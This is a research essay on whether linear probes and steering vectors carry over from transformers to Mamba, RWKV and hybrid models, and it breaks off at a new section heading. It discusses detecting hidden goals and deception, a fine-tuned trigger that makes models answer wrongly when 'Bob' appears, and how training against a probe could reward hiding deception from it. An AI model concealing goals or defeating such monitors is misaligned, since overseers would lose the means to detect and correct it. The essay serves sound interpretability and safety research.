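# Whether linear interpretability methods transfer across architectures only for salient, high-level concepts

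## Linear probes, steering and what it means for them to transfer

Linear interpretability methods read or change a concept inside a language model through a single direction in its internal activations or a weighted sum of them. The most common are linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a property is present, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs to change its output. Researchers developed both on transformers, long the standard architecture for language models, and safety researchers now rely on them to flag harmful requests and false statements.

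Many newer models carry context from word to word by means other than attention. In 2024 tests on two recurrent families, Mamba and RWKV, several linear interpretability methods still worked. But most such tests have used concepts that are easy to read, such as refusal, harm or truthfulness. It is less clear whether the methods also work for properties a model does not display, such as a hidden goal or an intent to deceive. Experiments on this question often simultaneously vary the architecture, the concept and how the property got into the model, whether through ordinary training, an instruction in the prompt or deliberate fine-tuning.

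### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token at every layer as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries, according to the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team. One can treat this list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a concept as a direction in that space.

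Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back to the vector. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) writes this as hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + vᵢ, where vᵢ is the output that layer component i computes from hᵢ. The running sum is the residual stream. Each output is added with weight one, so a contribution from layer 5 remains in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its opposite.

A linear probe takes the activation vector h and computes a score, w·h + b. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and a positive score means the probe classifies the property as present. The mean-difference direction is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it, which can be computed without fitting any weights. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction of this kind and α sets the strength.

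Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two positive film reviews give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two negative ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the mean-difference direction is v = (3, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5 scores the positive reviews 0.5 and 2.5 and both negative ones −1.5. A new review at (2, 1) scores −0.5, so the probe classifies it as negative. Steering with α = 0.5 adds 0.5v and moves the review to (3.5, 1), which scores 1. The later layers then work from a vector similar to a positive review's.

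The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here all four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.0. If one negative review had scored 1, it would have outranked one of the positives, and the AUROC would be 0.75. AUROC ignores the threshold. With b = −10, the ranking stays perfect but the probe classifies every review as negative, and balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, drops to 0.5. This matters for transfer because a new model can shift all the scores together without changing their order.

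A direction that predicts a property well may not control it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits of an AI agent in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and turned their weights into steering vectors. At α = 2, the autonomy vector cut the model's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Probes predicted two other traits almost equally well, explaining 79.2% of the variation in the labels for eagerness to use tools and 79.5% for risk calibration. The tool-use vector redirected the model's behaviour, but the risk vector only suppressed what the model had been doing, without producing any new behaviour. Five traits in one model are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, but they show that a good probe score cannot be treated as evidence of control.

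The direction a trained probe finds may not steer the model, partly because the probe puts weight on whatever separates the labelled examples, including small, dependable differences that the rest of the network may ignore. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model, amplifying the direction of a trained harm detector did not control refusal, whereas amplifying the mean-difference direction did. A probe can also recover information that the model has already used. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) told twelve models, for example, that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked "Where is the ball?" A linear probe could still recover "Alice" after the layer that used the name to find the garden. But when the state from that point was transplanted into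 another prompt, it was less able to redirect the answer, or could not redirect it at all.

### How the architectures differ

Everything so far concerns a single token's vector. Architectures differ mainly in how information from earlier tokens gets into it.

A transformer uses attention. The model keeps a stored record of every earlier token, and at each new token an attention layer compares a query with those records and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. The store grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it token by token. Bosco and Srinivasan give the update for one layer, here with s for the memory, x for the layer's input and y for its output:

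sₜ = exp(Δₜ A) sₜ₋₁ + (Δₜ Bₜ) xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ + D xₜ

The step size Δ, the input selection B and the readout C depend on the current token, while A and D are fixed after training. A larger Δ makes the layer write more of the current token into memory and keep less of the old content. This procedure is called a selective scan. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, and RWKV each use a different update rule. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) groups Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 together as linear attention because both compress the past into a fixed-size state.

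A fixed memory takes little compute but is poor at looking up an exact detail from far back, so a hybrid model combines recurrent layers with some attention layers. It can alternate the two kinds (a sequential hybrid) or run both inside one layer (a parallel hybrid). The 7B version of Zamba2, a hybrid that appears in several transfer experiments, has 81 layer positions, and thirteen of them are blocks that contain attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

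In all of these designs, a recurrent layer adds its output to the residual stream, as an attention layer does. Probing requires only a vector to read and steering only a place to add one, so researchers can apply both to state-space or hybrid models without changing the mathematics. This partly explains why the methods carried over at all.

The residual stream at one token is only part of the model's state, however. A transformer also stores earlier tokens, and a recurrent model has its memory. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers that come after a hybrid's last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. A probe on the current token can detect such content only once a layer has read it out of memory. Yap found something similar with steering. The autonomy vector had no effect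 when he added it only to the tokens the model was generating, but it had a clear effect when he added it while the model processed the prompt. Yap attributes this to the recurrent layers, but Qwen3.5's attention layers also store the prompt, and this result alone does not show which type of layer is responsible.

### Which current models are hybrids

Several of the leading open-weight model families combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B as eight repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, and the card for Qwen3.6-27B gives the same pattern repeated sixteen times. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models with mostly Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers (which run only a few of many sub-networks for each token) and a few self-attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in that family,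 which has 550 billion parameters.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is a hybrid, which is easy to miss because both of its layer types have "attention" in their names. Its model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear-attention mechanism of the same general kind as Gated DeltaNet, and 24 layers of gated multi-head latent attention. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the model's successor, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and changes only the other 24.

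| Model | Layers | Recurrent or linear-attention layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 gated attention |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 gated attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 108 | Mamba-2, interleaved with mixture-of-experts layers | a few self-attention |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 gated multi-head latent attention |
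| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 gated sparse attention |

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 open-weight entries by type. Only 21 are hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent or linear-attention layers, and one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. Pure state-space models such as Falcon-Mamba matter here mainly as test cases because, unlike hybrids, they have no attention.

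Kimi K3 also departs from the plain residual stream. Its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), describes Attention Residuals, which retrieve earlier layers' outputs selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. The input to layer l becomes Σ αᵢ→ₗ sᵢ, a weighted sum over earlier outputs sᵢ in which the weights are positive, add up to one and depend on the outputs themselves. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that this lets the model learn which earlier outputs to read. Researchers can still train a probe on the resulting vector, but steering is less straightforward, because a direction added to one layer's output no longer reaches every later layer at full strength, and adding it can change the weights. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash also alter the residual path and have a wider stream. Nearly all the results on transfer so far come from models with an ordinary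 stream, and they may not carry over to these designs unchanged.

### Two kinds of transfer

"The method transfers" can mean two different things. In refit transfer, researchers train the method again on the new model's activations and find that it works there too. In mapped transfer, they learn a map between two models' activation spaces, use it to carry a direction from one model into the other, and find that the direction still works. Yap's steering of Qwen3.5 is a refit, as is most of what people mean when they describe interpretability tools as independent of architecture.

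Each refit requires someone to choose the layer, the place within the layer and the steering strength again for the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan report that carrying one model's settings over unchanged fails. In their experiments, a refusal direction worked when they estimated it from a layer's output before it was added to the residual stream, but produced degenerate text when they estimated it from the accumulated sum.

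Refitting a probe in a new model can succeed even when mapping the old probe across fails. Two models can each have a clean direction for harm, but the angles between that direction and its neighbours (violence, illegality, medical language) can differ so much that no simple map aligns the two spaces. Mapping can also work better than refitting when labels are scarce. Fitting a map requires running the same prompts through both models but needs no labels, so a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples in the old model and then mapped into the new one can outperform a probe trained there on twenty. Bosco and Srinivasan found such an advantage for harm detection.

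The difference between refitting a probe and mapping it matters in practice when looking for a hidden goal. Refitting requires labelled activations from the suspected model, and investigators who could label them would hardly need the probe. With mapping, they can train the probe on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw, and then transfer it to the suspected model. This assumes that the goal is represented in a corresponding place in both models.

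How much a successful map proves depends on how free the map was. Let the columns of X be the source model's activations on a set of prompts and the columns of Y the target's on the same prompts, both with their averages subtracted. A free linear map, with the usual penalty on large weights (ridge regression), is the matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². An orthogonal, or Procrustes, map solves a stricter problem:

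minimise ‖QX − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. Q can rotate or reflect the space, but it preserves all lengths and angles. If truthfulness and sentiment are perpendicular in the source but at 45 degrees in the target, no rotation can fit both. An unconstrained map can change the angle between them, and it can also amplify a weak direction or remove one entirely. Because an unconstrained map is a regression that predicts the target's activations, it can construct the target's refusal direction from anything in the source that correlates with refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan use a rotation for this reason. A rotation also requires spaces of equal size, so models with different dimensions, such as Qwen3.5-9B with 4,096 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 2,048, need padding or reduction first.

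The claim that a rotation has no freedom to synthesise a direction is slightly too strong. Some rotation carries any given direction onto any other, and in 4,096 dimensions an orthogonal map still has about 8.4 million free parameters, against 16.8 million for an unconstrained one. The constraint matters only because one rotation must fit all directions together and then work on prompts that weren't used to fit it. The fit also favours whatever varies most. If half the prompts are harmful and half harmless, aligning the harm direction removes a large part of the error, while a direction along which the prompts barely differ has almost no effect on the result. A rotation fitted on ordinary prompts may therefore align two models very well and still be almost useless for locating a rarely active goal.

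### Three meanings of "salient"

The claim that linear methods transfer only for salient concepts can be read in at least three ways, and which concepts fit it depends on the reading.

In the statistical sense, a concept is salient if it accounts for a large share of the variance in activations. If a property shifts the average activation by a vector v and is present in a fraction p of the examples, it contributes p(1 − p)‖v‖² to the total variance. At p = ½ that is a quarter of ‖v‖². At one example in a thousand, the same shift contributes about 250 times less. Salience in this sense depends on the data set as much as on the model. Sentiment in film reviews, truth in a list of true and false statements, and refusal in an even mix of harmful and harmless requests are all prominent partly because researchers balanced the examples. Deception is usually rare in ordinary use, so it contributes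 little variance even if it shifts activations a lot. A goal that is active on every prompt has p = 1 and contributes no variance, so it can be detected only by comparing the model with one that lacks the goal, or on prompts where the goal makes a difference.

A concept could also be called salient if a probe can learn it from few examples. This has to be tested on fresh examples, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a hundred points. Labels for sentiment, factual truth and refusal are easy to get. Examples of hidden goals are harder to get because the natural unit is the whole model, so a thousand prompts run through one model organism are closer to one example than to a thousand. A probe that separates the organism from its unmodified original may be detecting a side effect of the fine-tuning rather than the goal. Deception is hard to label reliably.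 Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the outputs accordingly, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction.

The remaining sense is visibility in the text. A reader can see sentiment on the page and a refusal in the reply. Truthfulness is an intermediate case, because a reader has to check the sentence against the facts. Even that check does not reveal an intent to deceive, since the same false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake. A hidden goal may not affect the text until there is an occasion to act on it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes reveals the intent or the goal, and it is then no longer hidden in this sense.

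Here, a concept is "salient" if it carries much of the variance and can be read from few labels, and a property is "latent" if the visible text does not reveal it. A property could be both. The experiment with Alice comes close, because the question doesn't mention her and the answer doesn't name her, yet a linear probe recovered her name in every model that Kale and colleagues tested, including hybrids. But her name appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model needed it to produce the next word. There is much less reason for a model to represent a goal at a token where the goal has no bearing on the next word.

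## The case that only salient concepts transfer

A sceptic can accept every positive result on recurrent and hybrid models and still doubt that linear methods will find a hidden goal in such a model. There are several independent reasons for this doubt, based on how researchers picked the concepts they tested, which features account for most of a network's variance, and how a hidden goal gets into a model. Some of these reasons imply only that mapped transfer will fail, while a refitted probe will still work. Others, if correct, would make any linear method fail, on a transformer as much as on Mamba.

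### Tests that began with known successes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether three findings from the transformer literature reproduced in Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they reused an existing data set of two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. All seven were already steering targets in transformers.

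Such a design estimates how often a method that works on a transformer also works on a recurrent model. Suppose linear methods work for the same 30 of 100 safety-relevant concepts in transformers and recurrent models. A study that draws its test concepts from those 30 will correctly report perfect transfer, but it will give no information about the other 70, which may well include a hidden goal.

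The selection did not guarantee strong results. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of the survival-instinct answer by at most 0.15. In BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. A sceptic can point out that the evidence is thin even for familiar concepts. However, steering had a very weak effect on sycophancy in both models, which suggests that the concept affected that result more than the architecture did.

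One of the replications seems to go beyond salient concepts. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly, still recovered the right answer from prompts with "Bob", with an AUROC above 0.7 on hard questions. This is a real success, because the right answer was missing from the models' output. But the probes were trained to detect the correct answer to a question, for which labels were plentiful, rather than the rule that Bob's name triggers a wrong answer.

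Even truth can be easier to detect than it seems, because true and false answers in a dataset may differ in wording. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found this in TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple linear classifier that used only surface features of the sentences, without any model's activations, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. The best model on a public leaderboard for the benchmark scored 66.9%. A truth probe trained on such data could transfer between architectures by tracking these surface features, which any language model is likely to represent. Successful transfer on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a representation of truth transfers unless researchers control for wording, although the result does not show that any particular probe relied on surface features.

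Researchers have been slow to test interpretability methods on architectures other than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes these methods as developed and evaluated mostly on transformers. It lists how recurrent states store and update information among the questions that earlier work has not addressed.

### Easy features take most of the variance

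Broader tests might still favour salient concepts, because equally useful features do not explain equal shares of the variance in a network's representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to report two independent features of lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly and generalised to new data. Both features needed only a linear readout from the layer just before the output, so they played the same role there. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

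Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first end up accounting for more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Rarity also mattered. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network was perfectly accurate on both. A goal that a model learns late in fine-tuning and seldom acts on would account for less variance for both reasons.

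This matters for any method that treats variance as a measure of importance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They also compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems represent the same inputs as similar. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than each did to a network computing only easy ones. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many candidate features, and researchers also use them to match features between models. They are exposed to the same bias because their training rewards accurate reconstruction of whatever varies most.

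High similarity between architectures is therefore consistent with two explanations. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) suggest that different systems may mainly be converging on the easiest features, whether or not those matter most to what the systems compute. They also give a more optimistic explanation, that limits on what is efficient to compute or possible to learn push systems towards the same solutions throughout.

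The bias is not universal. In image networks with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for most of the variance, although colour was easier to learn. In networks without those connections, colour accounted for more. A concept that is salient in one architecture may therefore not be salient in another. Another experiment in the 2024 paper counts against the sceptical view. Adding the mean-difference direction for the hard feature flipped the network's answer on that feature without affecting its answer on the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than flipping the answer on the easy feature. A concept that accounts for little variance can thus remain fully readable and steerable for someone who has labels.

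### A map that explains 99% and loses the concept

Mapped transfer is more vulnerable, and a small example shows why. Suppose two models each have three activations per token, with variances of 100, 9 and 1. On neutral text, the first two coordinates agree exactly between the models, while the third coordinates are unrelated noise. A researcher fits a least-squares map from one model to the other on plenty of this text. Nothing in the source predicts the target's third coordinate, so the best prediction is its average, and the map becomes

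W = diag(1, 1, 0)

It explains 109 of the 110 units of variance in the target, or 99.1%.

Now suppose that both models represent deception on the third coordinate, which a deceptive prompt raises by 3. In the source, the direction v = (0, 0, 1) detects deception well. But Wv = (0, 0, 0), so the mapped probe gives every prompt in the target the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. A probe refitted on labelled activations from the target would use the third coordinate and, if the noise is normally distributed, reach an AUROC of about 0.98.

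The overall fit of 99.1% is accurate, but it reflects only the first two coordinates, so a high fit can hide a complete failure on the concept of interest. In this example, the target represents deception in exactly the same place as the source, and equally strongly. The AUROC is 0.5 because the map omits deception, so it does not show that the target lacks the concept.

Fitting W on different text could have preserved the direction. If half the prompts were deceptive, the third coordinates would vary together and the last entry of W would rise from 0 to about 0.69. With one deceptive prompt in a thousand, the entry would be about 0.009. Random error in that entry is about 0.01 even with ten thousand prompts, so the fitted value could easily have the wrong sign.

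A rotation would not shrink the third direction to zero. With only three coordinates, matching the first two also fixes the third, apart from its sign. But a real model has many low-variance directions. If a thousand of them were unrelated noise on the fitting text, the fit would have no basis for matching them up. The mapped direction would then typically have a cosine of about 0.03 with the correct one, and its AUROC would again be close to 0.5.

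Neuroscientists have faced the same problem when comparing models with brains. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes synthetic data optimised to resemble neural recordings. Some scores based on linear regression or CKA, another common similarity measure, could be high even when the synthetic data did not encode the task variables. When one component had much more variance than another, optimising these scores captured the lower-variance component only late. Optimising a score based on Procrustes alignment captured it sooner, because in that case the component was a real signal that could be matched.

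### Probes without labels find the most prominent feature

An investigator looking for an unknown goal usually has no labels, so a method that works without them would be valuable. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. CCS removes the average effect of the last word and then looks for a direction that assigns consistent probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions, by minimising

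[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises hedging between the answers. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can minimize the loss used by contrast-consistent search (CCS). Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the probe assigns probability p⁺ = h to the "yes" version of the question and p⁻ = 1 − h to the "no" version. The two probabilities add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. A probe that detects whether the question has an even number of letters therefore satisfies CCS as well as one that detects truth. The theorem does not establish which property a linear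 probe will find in practice, so the researchers also tested this.

Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, a set of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. The simpler methods and many of the CCS runs sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The result was similar when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. In a subtler version, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's answer rather than the correct one.

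Supervised logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments. Sentiment could still be read linearly from the activations, but it was no longer the most prominent feature. The argument therefore applies to searching for a concept, not to reading one that someone can already label.

More recent methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. One data set consisted of political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political stance. Most methods found the stance even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers argue that standard data sets make these methods look better than they are, because nothing in them is more salient than truth, the classes are balanced, and every question has an answer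 the model can give. They built data sets without these advantages, including one of computer commands in which 99% or all of the training examples were safe. No technique, including probes trained with labels on an easier task, did reliably well on any of the challenges. All the models in these two studies were transformers, so the difficulty arises even without a change of architecture.

### Goals with no text in common

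One reason to expect different models to share a direction for harm or sentiment is that they learn from much the same text, where those distinctions constantly matter. A goal that researchers instil by fine-tuning one model on a narrow set of examples has no such common source. Two laboratories could use different examples to give two models the same goal, and nothing in the training would favour the same internal representation.

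The evidence for this argument is indirect. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks which learned the same features in a different order had different representations, even when they behaved similarly. They also point out that a complex feature can be encoded in several ways that no linear map can convert into each other with full accuracy. For instance, a network can compute whether exactly one of two conditions holds by checking that at least one holds and that they don't both hold, or by checking for the first without the second and for the second without the first. Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate features. Models could likewise differ in how they represent a goal that they pursue only under some combination of conditions.

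*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test with an arbitrary preference. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which was better without telling it the rule. Their method, which looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing. The task, which they designed to be impossible, shows that such a method can only bring out preferences that pretraining has already made salient.

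Nobody had trained that model to prefer poems about the sun, though, so the test does not show how a model would represent such a preference after learning it. Fine-tuning might connect the model's existing concepts of the sun and of a good poem, which come from ordinary text and which other models would also have. The sceptic's argument is strongest for goals that cannot be built from familiar concepts in this way. Experiments on secrets trained into hybrid models test that argument more directly.

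### Behaviours without a single direction

Steering assumes that one direction represents a behaviour in every context. Braun (2025) examined when that assumption fails in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted publicly in 2026. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, Braun computed a mean-difference direction from 250 pairs of answers, added it at layer 13, and measured on 500 other questions whether the model's preference moved towards the target answer.

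On average, the effect was in the intended direction, but it went the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions, depending on the style of the training prompt. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% the direction of the effect on any one question is no more predictable than a coin toss.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the final steering vector. Differences that point in many directions largely cancel when averaged, which leaves a short steering vector. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The other measure was the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering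 direction, relative to their spread. Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven styles, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different styles had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. Yet behaviours that steered poorly with one style tended to steer poorly with the others. Braun concludes that the limit lies in how the model represents the behaviour. If so, a hidden goal could be hard to steer, because it may require quite different actions in different situations and so produce activation differences that point in various directions.

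The thesis does not establish that non-linear representation is the cause. Its evidence is correlational and comes from one transformer answering multiple-choice questions. Braun also trained classifiers that completely separated the two answers even for a poorly steerable behaviour, but tested them on the same 1,000 activations used for training. The result might suggest that the behaviour was readable but not steerable, although the separation may not hold on new examples.

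### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

The concepts discussed so far had some linear trace, even if it was weak or inconsistent, but a recurrent network can also store information in a form that no single direction captures. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. The final memory state had to hold the whole sequence.

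The smallest networks stored each token's position by magnitude. A token kept the same direction wherever it appeared, but the network added each token at a smaller scale than the one before. The number 0.472 holds three digits in a similar way. You can read the 4 from the size of the number, subtract 0.4, and then read the 7, but no fixed multiple of 0.472 gives the second digit. As the GRU repeated the sequence, it removed each token from its memory after producing it, so that it could read the next. The researchers call this an onion representation.

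To test the idea, they tried to change chosen tokens in the stored sequence. One method assumed that each position had its own linear subspace (a set of directions reserved for it), another assumed that each pair of neighbouring tokens had one, and a third assumed that scale encoded position. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of memory state | Linear, single tokens | Linear, token pairs | Onion |
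|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Linear methods failed entirely on the two smallest networks and worked perfectly on the largest. Csordás and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions available. Giving every token a separate direction for every position would take about 300 directions, and the second-smallest network had 64 dimensions. Large language models have far more dimensions but also far more to represent, so they do not rule out similar codes there. They did not test state-space models, and they note that the onion code suits reading a sequence in order but not general-purpose memory. The experiment refutes the strong claim that networks use only linear codes, but it is much weaker evidence that Mamba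 or Gated DeltaNet would store a goal in an onion code. Even if one did, a probe on the residual stream might still detect the goal once a layer had read it out of memory.

A model that conceals a property might also have been under pressure to make it unreadable. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can, in principle, compute with a feature without representing it in any linearly readable form. This cryptographic technique lets a computer perform arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. They add that the technique is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems tend towards simpler codes.

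Whether such pressure exists depends on the training. Penalising a model whenever a probe detects deception would reward any change that defeats the probe, including a change in how the model encodes deception. When a model is trained to keep a secret in conversation, the penalty depends only on the text it produces. The model still has to use the secret to avoid revealing it, and nothing in that training specifically rewards hiding it from a probe.

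## The case that safety-relevant properties are shared as well

Safety-relevant properties may be shared because state-space models and transformers usually learn to predict much the same text, in which people often lie, scheme and hide what they want. If this training gives capable models similar concepts in a similar linear form, a model that acquires a bad goal may build it from those concepts. Refusal, which researchers have already carried into a Mamba model, would then be an early example of a general rule. A refitted probe could detect deception in a recurrent model about as well as in a transformer, and a mapped probe might work too.

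### How similar are models trained on the same text?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions. None of these reasons depends on how a network moves information between tokens, and Huh and colleagues expect large models of different architectures to arrive at similar solutions.

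Huh and colleagues mainly measure how similar two models' representations are by comparing neighbours. They run the same inputs through both models and list, for each input, the k inputs closest to it in each model's activation space. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common. If k is ten and the lists for one sentence share six entries, that sentence scores 0.6. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues also gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

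Later work found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the similarity measure CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. By its formula, two sets of independent random noise with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 samples would have a CKA of about 0.8. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which inflates similarity more for deeper models because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs reached.

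After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a Procrustes-based score it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but with the neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. More able language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, without matching them on the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues call this a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a refutation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the concern that measured alignment may also partly reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling corrects for chance matches, but not for matches caused by a quirk of the data that affects both models.

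Agreement about neighbours does not guarantee mapped transfer. Twenty prompts could be spaced evenly along a straight line in one model and along a horseshoe in another. Each prompt would have the same two nearest neighbours in both models, so the score for k = 2 would be a perfect 1, yet no linear map can bend the line into the horseshoe. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes a related gap in the original argument, whose idealised mathematics implies that distances agree, but whose neighbour measure does not constrain them.

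Defenders can reply that most of this criticism concerns images and text, whereas transfer between language models needs only text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million, which gave each input much closer alternatives. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The paper also gave six language models captions of photographs and compared how each model ordered the distances between captions of the same kind of object. The correlations between models from different families were between 0.94 and 0.98.

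This also partly answers the objection that similarity scores reflect only the few features with the most variance. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions, vision and language models agreed fairly well (0.75), and agreement fell to 0.55 as they added weaker ones. Pairs of models from the same modality showed no such decline, so they seem to share some finer structure too. But the captions described ordinary objects, so rare properties had almost no effect on the scores. Comparing model families also doesn't test whether attention-based and recurrent models agree.

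Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a system built for one purpose may use shortcuts that other systems don't share. Training a model to pursue and conceal one particular goal seems closer to building a single-purpose system. Anyone who argues that safety-relevant properties are shared therefore has to show that such training mostly reuses what the model learned from general text.

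### Why predicting the next token favours linear codes

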